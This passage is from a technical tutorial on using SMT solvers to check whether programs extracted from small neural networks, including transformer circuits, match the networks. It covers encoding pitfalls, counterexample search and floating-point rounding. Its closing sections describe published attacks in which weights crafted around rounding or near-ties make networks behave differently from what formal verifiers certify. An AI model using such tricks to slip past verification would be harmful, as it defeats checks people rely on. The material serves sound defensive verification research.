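The encoder may pad shorter inputs to the maximum length, but the Python program receives a list without padding, so its loop stops at the last real token. The formula has a copy of the loop body for every position up to the maximum, and the copies at padded positions must leave all variables unchanged. Otherwise, a program that counts the tokens other than marks would also count the padding. The translation of `tokens[-1]` must depend on the length n because the position of the last token does. For lengths up to 3, it becomes ite(n = 3, x₃, ite(n = 2, x₂, x₁)). Using a separate query for each length avoids both problems.

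Languages compute remainders differently when negative numbers are involved, as they are when a bracket counter drops below zero. In Python, −1 % 2 is 1, because the remainder takes the sign of the divisor. In C it is −1, and SMT-LIB's signed remainder for fixed-width integers gives the same result. If the formula uses that remainder, a test such as `d % 2 == 1` is true in Python but false in the formula when `d` is −1. SMT-LIB's `mod` for ordinary integers is never negative, so it matches Python whenever the divisor is positive. The two can differ when the divisor is negative. For example, 7 % −3 is −2 in Python, but `mod` gives 1.

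Indexing can differ even when Python raises no error. Take a candidate that is meant to detect two marks in a row:

```
any(tokens[i] == 1 and tokens[i-1] == 1 for i in range(3))
```

At i = 0, Python reads `tokens[-1]`, the last token, so the program returns True on 101 even though the two marks are not adjacent. An encoder that assumes a letter before the first position gets False. If the network also outputs False on 101, the query misses this disagreement, and the solver may wrongly report that the network and the Python program are equivalent. Python raises an error for an index past the end, such as `tokens[3]` in a list of three, but an SMT array returns some value for every index. Unless a constraint fixes that value, the solver can choose one that makes the network and the program disagree.

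### Enumerating programs and solving for constants

In the simplest kind of search, the researcher writes templates and the computer tries every way of filling them in. Somani wrote in his announcement of *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* that he had designed the DSL by hand around a few motifs and that the search was not yet clever. Small templates don't need a clever search. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a toggle template has 16 choices for the set of tokens that flip the flag and two for its starting value, which makes 32 programs. But with the same vocabulary, a state machine with three states has 12 pairs of state and token, each with three possible next states, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 transition tables.

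A more general search combines the primitives of the DSL into larger and larger programs. Feser and Dillig explain that the number of programs grows exponentially with search depth, and that a common remedy is observational equivalence. If two programs give the same output on every example supplied, the search keeps only one.

If the examples don't cover D, the search may discard the right program. For instance, given only 000, 010 and 111, a search that prefers short programs might drop the toggle and keep the cruder program that returns "open" whenever the input contains a mark. It would have to add a counterexample such as 110 to its examples and bring the toggle back. Counterexample-guided search is based on this idea.

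A researcher can leave the template's constants as unknowns for the solver instead of trying values one at a time. The question is then whether some choice of constants makes the program agree with the network on every input in D. *Template-Based Circuit Understanding* uses an SMT solver on the same kind of exists/forall problem for digital hardware. It shows that part of a circuit is equivalent to a reference implementation while finding how their inputs and outputs correspond and how to set the control signals.

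On a small domain, the encoder can replace "for every input" with one copy of the program per input, with the network's output filled in. For example, one template for the quotation network answers "open" when the input has at least θ marks. The network outputs "open" on 100, so θ can be at most 1. It outputs "not open" on 110, so θ must be more than 2. No θ satisfies both constraints, so these two inputs rule out every program in the template.

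A different template outputs "open" when the number of marks leaves remainder r when divided by m, with m between 2 and 4. The sequence 100 forces r = 1, and 111 then forces m = 2, because 3 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. These constants also give the right answers for zero and two marks, so the solver has found parity, the function the toggle computes.

### Programs read off trained models

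A researcher can also train a network in a form that converts directly into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that each part corresponds to a program operation. It uses two operations from RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. The `select` operation marks the positions that match a condition, and `aggregate` combines the values at those positions.

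A Transformer Program keeps information in separate named variables, starting with the token and its position, whereas an ordinary transformer passes information between layers as lists of numbers in which many features overlap. Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A learned table assigns one matching key value to each query value. The head finds the closest position with that key value and copies that position's value variable into a new variable. If no position matches, it copies from the first position, which holds the beginning-of-sequence marker.

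In one task, the model reads a sequence of alternating letters and numbers that ends in a letter, and must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The learned program uses two heads. The first copies the preceding token into each position, so the position holding 1 also stores "a". The second uses the final "a" as its query, finds the position with the copied "a", and copies the 1.

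Other heads sum values from all matching positions, which lets a model count. The feed-forward layers, which act on one position at a time, become lookup tables. With two input variables of eight values each, a table has 64 rows. The final classifier keeps real-valued weights.

Training cannot adjust such all-or-nothing choices in small steps. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over the options, gradually sharpen it, and keep the most probable option at the end. This last step can change the model substantially. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, an addition model answered 90.5 per cent of sequences correctly while its choices were still soft, but the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got all the answer digits right on only 14.16 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore evaluate the soft model, the discrete model and the Python program separately.

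The discrete operations are easy to express as constraints. Let mᵢⱼ be true when the key at position j matches the query at position i. Since both take finitely many values, mᵢⱼ is a table lookup. A counting head then computes

cᵢ = ite(mᵢ₁, 1, 0) + … + ite(mᵢₙ, 1, 0)

A head that copies from the closest match becomes nested choices in order of distance. If position 3 can attend only to positions 0, 1 and 2, its output is

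ite(m₃₂, v₂, ite(m₃₁, v₁, v₀))

Here vⱼ is the value at position j, and v₀ is the value used when no position matches. When attention runs in both directions, positions 1 and 3 are equally close to position 2, so the formula must break the tie the same way the Python function does.

TransformerProgramVerification, the tool that Lee and colleagues used, rebuilds the discrete model from its saved weights and translates its operations into Z3 constraints. For each total length, the query fixes which symbols are allowed and where the beginning and end markers go. The queries check the rebuilt model against a statement of the task's correct answers, instead of checking a network against a reference program. The tool loads the extracted Python separately, to run it on the inputs that Z3 returns.

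A program that matches its model exactly can still be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues obtained a sorting program that had about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and relied on various heuristics. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Lee and colleagues' two programs for ranking values by frequency each had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

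### What other methods accept as a match

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs. Their Discrete Transformer resembles a Transformer Program, but its variables are real numbers. They test whether each attention head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window. For the feed-forward parts, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs.

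The extracted program is evaluated on a test set, with each output rounded to the nearest integer where the task calls for integers. The typical size of the error before rounding is also reported. The programs for 20 of 24 integer tasks reached an accuracy of 1.00. The program for balanced parentheses reached 0.98, so it would fail a bounded equivalence check.

If a program's outputs are rounded, the encoded program has to include the rounding. For example, one extracted program computes whether exactly one of two bits is 1. With the printed coefficients, which are given to two decimals, it outputs about 0.006 for 00, 0.995 for 01 and 10, and −0.014 for 11. Rounded to the nearest integer, these outputs are correct on all four inputs, but a query that compared the raw outputs with 0 and 1 would find a disagreement on every input.

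In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) study attention heads in ordinary pretrained language models. They give another language model a summary of which tokens a head attends to and ask it for a Python program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text. They rank programs by the overlap between predicted and actual weights, which is the sum of the smaller weight at each entry divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two tokens and the program puts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The best program for each head in GPT-2 had an overlap of 69 per cent on average.

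Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the programs preserve much of what the models need, but some of those heads may have mattered little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone.

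Both groups' tests allow some error. When Somani replaces attention heads with programs, he instead requires the circuit's projected decision to be right on every input in the declared domain. He uses overlap only as a diagnostic, because different attention patterns can lead to the same decision. In his small model, the accepted programs attended to sets of positions that overlapped with the original heads' by 0.69 to 0.88. A rule requiring an overlap of at least 0.9 would have rejected all of them, even though the decisions were right on every input.

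### When the search finds no program

A failed search shows only that the search found no matching program in this DSL. Some matching program always exists on a finite domain, because a program can list every input in D with the network's answer. It remains uncertain whether any matching program is short enough to be a useful explanation.

How much a failed search rules out depends on which programs it checked. If the solver refutes every program in a finite family of templates, as in Somani's quotation search, none of them matches the surrogate, but programs outside the family might. If the search ran out of time or tried only programs that a language model suggested, there might still be a match within the search's own DSL.

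Training can also miss programs that its restrictions allow. Friedman and colleagues report that for many tasks they could write a Transformer Program with perfect accuracy, but training failed to find it. Their best learned program for ordering tokens by frequency got only 75.69 per cent of output tokens right. Lee and colleagues later wrote a correct program for this task by hand for a bounded range of inputs, using a lookup table whose size grows roughly as Nⱽ for sequences of length N over V symbols.

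Somani proposes extending the DSL with operations for scanning, matching and keeping a small stack. He also suggests using counterexamples to decide what to add, since they may reveal a missing predicate or state variable. For instance, the program that remembers only the last quotation mark fails on a double mark inside a single-quoted string, so it needs to remember which mark opened the string.

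## The disagreement query and its counterexamples

With the network and a candidate program both written as constraints, the encoder can join them into one formula:

(the tokens are in D) and (network constraints) and (program constraints) and (the answers differ)

The two halves must share the token variables. If each had its own copy, the solver could give 100 to the network and 000 to the program and report a disagreement between outputs for two different inputs. All other variables should belong to one half only. If both halves used the name c₁ for different numbers, the solver would have to give those numbers the same value, and the query would exclude any input for which they differ.

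Eleftheriadis and colleagues build this kind of formula for two networks, and it needs little change when a program replaces one of them. Suppose there are two candidate tokens with logits y₁ and y₂, ties go to the first, and P is the number of the token that the program chooses. The answers differ when

(y₁ ≥ y₂ and P = 2) or (y₂ > y₁ and P = 1)

The query compares decisions and ignores the exact logits, and this choice can change the result. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained pairs of networks to detect three or more consecutive 1s in a string of ten bits, then used Z3 to check whether the networks in each pair differed. When any difference in the raw outputs counted, Z3 found one for all eight pairs in about a second or less. When only a difference in the decision counted, it proved one of those pairs equivalent. One network in that pair had a single hidden layer of 35 neurons, and the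 other had two of 15.

### A wrong candidate, solved by hand

Take the candidate that answers "open" whenever the sequence contains at least one mark. To compare it with the quotation network, the encoder adds these lines to the network's SMT-LIB code:

```
(define-fun program_open () Bool
  (or (= t1 1) (= t2 1) (= t3 1)))
(assert (distinct network_open program_open))
(check-sat)
(get-value (t1 t2 t3))
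```

The network and the program would disagree if the network output "open" when the program did not. That would require y > 1/2 and s = 0, but y is 0 when s is 0, so it cannot happen.

The other possibility is that the program outputs "open" when the network does not, which requires s ≥ 1 and y ≤ 1/2. ReLU(s) is always active, so only the phases of the other two ReLUs are undecided. If both are inactive, s is at most 1, so s = 1 and y = 1, which violates y ≤ 1/2.

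If ReLU(s − 1) is active and ReLU(s − 2) is inactive, s lies between 1 and 2 and y = 2 − s. For y to be at most 1/2, s must be at least 3/2. Simplex might return exactly 3/2, but s is a sum of whole numbers, so the solver tries s ≤ 1 and s ≥ 2 separately. Only s = 2 remains, and it gives y = 0. The solver now needs three tokens that are each 0 or 1 and add up to 2, and it can return:

```
sat
((t1 1) (t2 1) (t3 0))
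```

The solver could also have returned 101 or 011. Once it has found one solution, it does not need to check the case where both ReLUs are active.

### Why the toggle program passes

For the toggle program, the encoder replaces `program_open` with the final flag, o₃. A disagreement now requires the network to output "open" while o₃ is false, or "not open" while o₃ is true. The solver has to rule out both in every combination of phases:

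| ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | y | When the network outputs "open" | When it outputs "not open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | s, with s ≤ 1 | s = 1, so o₃ is true | s = 0, so o₃ is false |
| active | inactive | 2 − s, with 1 ≤ s ≤ 2 | s = 1, so o₃ is true | s = 2, so o₃ is false |
| active | active | s − 2, with 2 ≤ s ≤ 3 | s = 3, so o₃ is true | s = 2, so o₃ is false |
| inactive | active | none | no such s | no such s |

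No combination allows a disagreement, so the query is unsatisfiable.

A person fills in the last two columns by noticing that o₃ is true exactly when s is odd, but the formula does not contain that fact. The network's half of the formula depends only on the sum of the tokens, while the program's half processes them one at a time. So when s = 1, the solver may have to try 100, 010 and 001 in turn and follow the flag through each.

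This difference between the two candidates is typical. A solver can stop at the first disagreement it finds, but to prove there is none, it has to rule out every possibility. Eleftheriadis and colleagues found that satisfiable queries usually took much less time than unsatisfiable ones. In their ten-bit experiment, Z3 found a difference in decisions for each of the two smallest pairs in under half a second, but took 182 seconds to prove the third pair equivalent.

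A query's slowness is not good evidence that it is unsatisfiable. Z3 found differences in the next three pairs, which were larger, after 86, 240 and 450 seconds. It reached the ten-minute limit on the last two pairs, so we don't know whether they differ.

### Decoding and replay

A satisfying assignment gives a value to every variable in the formula. For the cruder candidate, it includes the three tokens, s = 2, ReLU outputs of 2, 1 and 0, and y = 0. The tokens are the input, and the other values are predictions of what the network and the program will compute from them.

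Decoding recovers the input in the form the real code accepts. With one-hot variables, the token at each position is the one whose Boolean is true. The decoder then removes any padding and, if the network's code expects text, converts the token numbers to text.

The researcher then runs the network and the Python function on the decoded input, a step called replay. If the network returns "not open" for 110 and the Python function returns "open", the counterexample is real. Anyone can repeat the two runs, so the result no longer depends on the solver or the encoding.

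If the counterexample is spurious, the encoding is wrong somewhere, and comparing the solver's predictions with the real values can show where. For example, the Python function for the earlier candidate that looks for two marks in a row returns True on 101, but a careless formula gives False. If the network also returns True on 101, the solver will report a disagreement there and replay will find none. The solver predicted the network's output correctly but not the program's, so the error is in the program's half of the encoding.

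Lee and colleagues automate this procedure. When the extracted Python turns out to give the required answer, their software excludes that input and searches again. In outline:

```
for attempt in range(20):
    answer, x = solve(query)
    if answer == "unsat":
        return "no violation in the encoding"
    if answer == "unknown":
        return "inconclusive"
    if python_is_wrong_on(x):
        return x
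    query = query and (tokens != x)
return "inconclusive"
```

A time-out counts as "unknown" here. Adding the constraint "not (t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0 and t₃ = 1)", for example, excludes 101.

Without a limit, this loop could run for a very long time, because each exclusion removes one input and an encoding that handles padding wrongly might produce thousands of spurious counterexamples. Lee and colleagues stop after twenty attempts and treat the result as inconclusive.

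The loop can also end with "unsatisfiable" after a few exclusions. Replay has already checked the excluded inputs, but they showed that the formula and the program differ somewhere. The same error could make the solver miss a real disagreement on another input, so it is safer to repair the encoding and run the query again.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A real counterexample rules out the current program, and the network's output on that input can also serve as a new example that every later candidate has to match.

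Counterexample-guided synthesis uses the disagreement query to search for a program. The search proposes a candidate that matches the network on all the examples so far, and the solver checks whether they also agree on all of D. If the solver returns a counterexample, the search adds it to the examples and proposes another candidate. The process succeeds when a query is unsatisfiable. It fails when no program in the DSL matches all the examples, or when the solver returns "unknown".

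Suppose the search for a program that matches the quotation network starts with three examples: "not open" for 000, and "open" for 010 and 111. It could then proceed like this:

| Candidate: answer "open" if… | Solver's answer | New example |
|---|---|---|
| there is at least one mark | 110 | 110 is "not open" |
| there is a mark, and the first and last tokens are equal | 100 | 100 is "open" |
| the flag is true after flipping at every mark | unsatisfiable | |

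The second candidate looks odd, but it matches all four examples available at that point. A search does not favor natural programs over odd ones unless its designer adds a preference, such as for shorter programs.

A counterexample usually eliminates more candidates than the one that produced it. The program "open if the middle token is a mark" also matches the three starting examples, but the counterexample 110 rules it out without a solver query.

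On a finite domain, the process eventually runs out of counterexamples. Each candidate already matches the network on every example, so any counterexample must be a new input. With the eight sequences here, there can be at most eight starting examples and counterexamples in total. Ideally, the search needs far fewer inputs than D contains.

The same method can find values for the constants in a template. One solver call chooses values that work for all the examples, and another looks for an input on which they fail. This is a common way to solve exists/forall problems like the one in *Template-Based Circuit Understanding*.

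### A quotation program refuted and a bracket program certified

Somani obtained both kinds of answer when he compared programs with surrogates for two sparse circuits, one that tracks quotation marks and one that counts brackets. In both tasks, the program agreed with every example used to fit or select it, so the two explanations were equally good on those examples.

For the quotation task, the solver returned the input [2, 0, 2]. These numbers are symbols in a small abstract vocabulary, where 2 stands for an exclamation mark and 0 for a double quotation mark. The program's next symbol was a double quotation mark, but the surrogate's was a single quotation mark.

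Somani reports that the original circuit also chose a single quotation mark. Since the circuit and the surrogate both disagree with the program, the input refutes the program as a description of either one. The surrogate's choice alone would not have refuted it for the circuit, because the surrogate could have made an error that the circuit does not make.

The program gave the answer a Python programmer would expect, since a string opened with a double quotation mark should close with one. It still failed, because it was meant to describe what the circuit does, including any mistakes. A researcher who tested the program only against the rules of Python would have counted this input as a success.

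One input can eliminate a whole template family if every program in the family that fits the earlier examples gives the same wrong answer on that input, as happened here.

For the bracket task, the query was unsatisfiable, so the compact program the search found agrees with the surrogate on every input in the bounded domain, including inputs not used to select it. The proof is about the surrogate, so it applies to the circuit only where the two match.

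### Asking for a better counterexample

A solver returns the first solution it finds, which may be a long sequence full of irrelevant tokens. The researcher can change the query to get a more useful one.

To find a shortest counterexample, one can pose a separate query for each length, starting with the shortest. If the queries for lengths 1 and 2 are unsatisfiable and the one for length 3 is satisfiable, the shortest counterexample has three tokens. If the query for length 2 times out instead, a two-token counterexample might still exist. Some solvers, including Z3, can also minimise a quantity directly, such as the number of marks in the sequence.

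Some of the failures that Lee and colleagues print are short enough to suggest what went wrong, though they do not claim that these are the shortest possible. Their addition program returns 31 for 19 + 22, which is the result of not carrying the 1. Their program for reversing a list turns [3, 1, 3] into [3, 3, 3], so it changes a value even though the correct output is identical to the input.

A longer counterexample can be more informative than the shortest one. Lee and colleagues trained a model to list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent, using sequences of three to seven values. The program extracted from it fails on a two-value sequence, which is an error in the task, but that sequence is shorter than any in the training data. The program also fails on [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], where it returns [4, 1, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. This failure is better evidence of what the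 model learned, because the sequence's length is within the training range.

The query can also require the network's preferred logit to exceed the other by a minimum margin, which excludes near-ties that a small rounding error could reverse. If this query is unsatisfiable, a disagreement with a smaller margin may still exist, so the original query is still needed to prove agreement.

When two candidates both match all the examples, the researcher can ask the solver for an input on which they differ. This query leaves out the network, so it is often much easier to solve. Running the network on that input then eliminates at least one candidate. If the candidates are "at least one mark" and the toggle, the solver might return 110, and the network's output of "not open" eliminates "at least one mark".

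A researcher can also exclude failures that are already explained. For example, if a histogram program cannot output seven, the researcher can add the constraint that no value occurs seven times. Any further counterexample must then have another cause.

### Diagnosing the seven-fours failure

The histogram program returned six for seven copies of 4. Lee and colleagues could follow its calculation and find the step that failed because the program is readable Python.

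At a position that holds a 4, the program's `select` operation marks all seven positions that hold a 4. The next operation adds 1 for each marked position and correctly gets 7.

The classifier then uses a table of learned weights to turn the count and other computed features into a score for each possible answer. The table has one column for each answer in the training data, and those answers run from 1 to 6. The program returns the answer with the highest score, so it can't return 7, whatever the features are.

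The diagnosis implies that the program fails on at least six inputs, more than the solver had found, because an input made of seven copies of any of the six symbols requires the answer seven.

Lee and colleagues responded by adding training examples in which one value fills at least half of the sequence, many of them with all values identical. This supplied the missing answer, and they retrained the whole model. A retrained program answers seven for seven copies of 4, but the way it does so is unexpected. These are the scores for six and seven at the first position:

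| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s, which is 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of that count over all seven positions, which is 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count alone still favours six. The answer is seven because a later operation adds the seven counts to get 49, and the classifier weights that sum much more heavily towards seven. Someone who read only the counting code would probably guess the wrong reason for the correct answer.

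The missing column does not explain every failure of this kind. The second histogram model got 42 inputs wrong, and most of these errors involved a value that occurred six times, even though six was one of the model's possible answers.

The frequency-ranking program shows another way a correct count can lead to a wrong answer. Before retraining, it returned [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1] for the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], even though it correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 would have scored 15.894 in the second position and 4 would have scored 15.797. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program returned 4.

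### How common the failures are

One counterexample proves that a claim about every input is false, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails. The cruder quotation program fails on three of eight sequences, but the solver's first answer would look the same if the program failed on only one.

A researcher can count the failures by excluding each counterexample and rerunning the query until it is unsatisfiable. For the cruder program, the solver would return 110, 101 and 011 in some order, and the fourth query would be unsatisfiable. This works when there are few failures, but when there are thousands, it is usually more practical to run the network and the program on every input or on a random sample. The solver's first hundred counterexamples would be a poor sample because they depend on its search order and may all be similar.

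One input is enough, however, to prove a claim about existence. Somani tests whether each connection in a circuit matters by comparing the circuit with a copy that lacks the connection. If their decisions differ on even one input, the connection matters somewhere. He also recorded every such input for a circuit of three connections in a model the size of GPT-2. Removing any one connection changed the decision on 640 of the 1,280 prompts, which the first input alone could not have shown.

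Retraining a model can fix one failure but raise the overall failure rate. Lee and colleagues had a sorting program that turned six copies of 3 into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. They added training examples with many repeated values, as they had for the histogram task, and retrained five models. All five then gave the right answer for six copies of any symbol, but the average number of failures across all 19,530 inputs in the domain rose from 11 with ordinary training to 47.8.

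A different mixture of examples later produced one sorting model with no failures, while the other four models trained on the same mixture each had between 1 and 68. Lee and colleagues selected the model with no failures from about 30 exploratory retraining runs, so they do not claim to have found a reliable repair.

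## What the proof takes on trust: specification, encoder, arithmetic and solver

A researcher can check a counterexample by running it, but an "unsatisfiable" answer gives them no input to run. It means only that one formula has no solution. For this to prove that the network and the program agree in practice, the formula must state the intended claim and describe both of them correctly. Rounding on the real hardware must also leave every decision unchanged, and the solver must be correct.

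### Claims that are weaker than they sound

The projected decision ignores every token outside the candidate set T, so a program can agree with the network even on an input where the network would produce a token outside T, such as a comma. Somani therefore treats the choice of T as part of the specification and does not claim equivalence over the full vocabulary. To rule this out, a researcher can add a second query that searches for an input in D on which some token outside T scores at least as high as every token in T.

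A stated property can also omit part of the task. In the frequency-ranking task of Lee and colleagues, values that occur equally often must be output in the order they first appear in the input. The property in their solver query required every distinct value to appear and the counts never to increase along the output, but it did not constrain the order of ties. For the input [0, 1, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 0, 2], but the property would also accept [1, 2, 0].

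This did not invalidate their findings, because the solver returned counterexamples, and any output that breaks the weaker rule also breaks the full one. But an "unsatisfiable" answer would have left ties unchecked, and their earlier error analysis had found that failures often involved ties.

The domain is also part of the claim. Somani's first set of prompts for the GPT-2-scale model had 128 rows, but these were 16 templates repeated eight times, so a proof covering every row would have covered only 16 distinct cases. Lee and colleagues found that the addition generator they had inherited gave the second number only one digit, although the task allowed two. A domain copied from that generator would have left out 19 + 22, which their final addition program gets wrong.

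### Constraints that no input satisfies

A query can also be unsatisfiable because its description of D contradicts itself. Suppose the encoder for the quotation example handles sequences of length 2 by putting a padding token, numbered 2, in the third position. It forgets to extend the range of allowed tokens:

```
(assert (and (<= 0 t1 1) (<= 0 t2 1) (<= 0 t3 1)))
(assert (= t3 2))
(check-sat)
```

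The solver returns `unsat` because t₃ cannot be both 2 and at most 1. Adding constraints cannot make the formula satisfiable, so every program would pass, including one that always returns "open". This result is vacuous, meaning that the claim holds only because no input satisfies the constraints.

The test is to submit the constraints for D on their own, as in this code. The solver should return "satisfiable" and values that decode to a legal sequence. If each length has its own query, each query needs its own test, because the error above does not affect length 3.

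The network's or the program's constraints may contain a contradiction as well, so the next test includes both and leaves out only the requirement that the answers differ. This test can still miss an error that excludes only some inputs. With the wrong upper bound of 0.5 on ReLU(s − 2), the formula excludes the sequence 111 but can still be satisfied by the other seven. To find this error, the researcher has to fix the tokens to 111, which makes the solver return `unsat`. Somani ran a check of this kind on the GPT-2-scale circuit and confirmed that 9,216 constraints on its LeakyReLUs, a variant of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs, could be satisfied.

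### A correct proof about the wrong network

PyTorch's standard linear layer stores one row of weights for each output neuron, whereas Hugging Face's GPT-2 code stores one column. An encoder written for the wrong layout transposes the matrix, and no error message appears if the matrix is square.

Take a network with two tokens x₁ and x₂ whose first layer has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). It answers "yes" when h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is above 1/2, which happens only for the input 10. Transposing the matrix gives the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the encoded h₁ is ReLU(x₁):

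| Input | z₁ in the network | z₁ in the encoding | h₁ in the network | h₁ in the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The solver would prove this encoding equivalent to a program that outputs "yes" whenever the first token is a mark, but the real network disagrees with that program on 11.

An agreement test can catch the mistake. The researcher fixes the tokens in the formula to one input, has the solver compute the remaining values, and compares them with the values from the running network. It helps to compare intermediate values, since comparing only h₁ reveals the error on one of the four inputs, while comparing z₁ as well reveals it on two. Testing only full-length sequences cannot expose a wrong padding rule, because they contain no padding.

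For the GPT-2-scale circuit, the largest difference in any candidate logit between Somani's exact encoding and PyTorch was 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. This is probably rounding, since an error such as a transposed matrix would almost certainly produce a much larger difference. Somani also compared two encodings of the circuit. The first keeps every intermediate value as a variable. The second, which he used for the final results, computes the exact logits for one prompt at a time. They agreed on all eight prompts he tried, which is good evidence that the second encoding is right, though an error in the exported weights would affect both.

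Averages are a poor substitute for such comparisons. In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) rebuilt the layers of several language models in a simpler form, copying the weights directly. In TinyLlama, the error per layer averaged about 0.38 and reached about 2.03 in the worst layer. Yet the rebuilt model's perplexity was within about 0.00006 of the original's, so the copy would have looked almost exact if judged by perplexity alone.

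Andric issues a certificate for each rebuilt layer. The certificate records the measured errors and a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. Anyone can use the hash to confirm that the result applies to the file they have. Andric describes these certificates as repeatable measurements on the tested prompts, not proofs about every input.

### Exact fractions and rounded numbers

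The weights can be exported without loss, because a floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two and is therefore an exact fraction. Bollig defines a network's weights and biases as fractions. The solver's calculation can still differ from the hardware's, because Z3 keeps the results of linear arithmetic as exact fractions, whereas hardware rounds each result to a number that its format can store.

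In the usual 32-bit format, the numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Suppose a neuron adds a bias of 100,000,000 to a token x, which is 0 or 1, and the next layer subtracts 100,000,000 again. In exact arithmetic y = x, so a network that answers "open" when y > 1/2 agrees with the program `x == 1`. On hardware, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, and for x = 1

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

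The running network therefore outputs "not open" for both tokens. It disagrees with the program on half of D, even though the disagreement query is unsatisfiable.

The order of addition also matters. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built image classifiers around sums like these, so that changing the precision or the order of addition changes the predicted class. On one graphics processor, one of their networks classified 0.11 per cent of test images correctly when PyTorch processed them one at a time, and 98.11 per cent in groups of ten. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of their networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the behaviour appears only with rounding in the deployed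 network.

Szász and colleagues chose their weights to cause this, and trained weights rarely cancel so drastically. Near-ties are a more common problem. In a frequency-ranking program by Lee and colleagues, the two highest scores for an output position were 13.77100 and 13.76628. These are easy to tell apart in 32-bit arithmetic, but in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, the representable numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart, so both scores would round to 13.75 and tie.

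While preparing his GPT-2-scale model, Somani replaced its normalisation steps with fixed affine maps and merged each map into the next layer. In exact arithmetic, merging leaves the model's outputs unchanged. His first comparison of the merged and unmerged versions showed a large discrepancy, because merging had changed the order of operations and BF16 rounding affected the two versions differently. He repeated the merge in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the versions in 32-bit. The largest logit difference was then 6.58 × 10⁻⁵, and both versions ranked the same token first throughout the comparison. This is good evidence that he merged the layers correctly, but a copy running in BF16 could still rank a different token first when the top logits are nearly tied.

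### Attacks through rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can look for such near-ties. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that checks whether any sufficiently small change to an image alters its predicted class. They dimmed an image until it only just passed this check, then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing class. They then made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image's pixels until rounding changed the predicted class.

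The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of computing the same layers in PyTorch). On the 32 colour images, it succeeded 25 times against a fast method with larger rounding errors, and between 6 and 16 times against each of the other four.

An attacker cannot change a token by 10⁻⁷, so this attack does not directly apply to a finite domain of sequences. But a finite domain gives no protection if the attacker controls the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) added a bias of one million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example with 100,000,000. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

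A formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently when run, even though every pixel had one of the 256 ordinary brightness levels. The same search found no such failure in three naturally trained models. This attack is less of a concern for someone who trained the network than for someone who received the weights from a stranger.

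### Ruling out a flipped decision

If rounding changes each logit by at most e, it can narrow the gap between two logits by at most 2e. The researcher can therefore extend the disagreement query to include inputs on which the logit for the program's answer exceeds the next largest logit by 2e or less. If the extended query is unsatisfiable, rounding cannot change the network's decision on any input in D.

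The difficulty is finding e. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. With 20 products whose absolute values add up to 50, that is about 0.00006. The next layer's inputs already contain these errors, so its bound must include them multiplied by its weights. In the example with 100,000,000, the bound for the first addition alone is about 6, far larger than the distance of 1/2 between y and the threshold, so the network correctly fails the margin test.

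Murray's remedy also bounds the rounding error and requires a larger margin. Murray proved the theory behind the bounds in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is separate Python code that has no such proof. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a margin just because it seems generous, since someone who controls the weights can scale up the logits and their errors together.

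Another remedy is to encode the rounding. SMT-LIB has a theory of floating-point numbers, in which `(fp.add RNE a b)` means addition rounded to the nearest number in the format. With this theory, the solver would find the disagreement at x = 1. Jia and Rinard note that solvers built for neural networks give up this exactness for speed. The formula must also add in the same order as the hardware, and Szász and colleagues point out that this order can vary between runs.

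Some networks avoid rounding error. Every value in the quotation network is a small whole number, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent all whole numbers up to 16,777,216 exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest a more general approach that restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding each output to the nearest allowed value removes any error.

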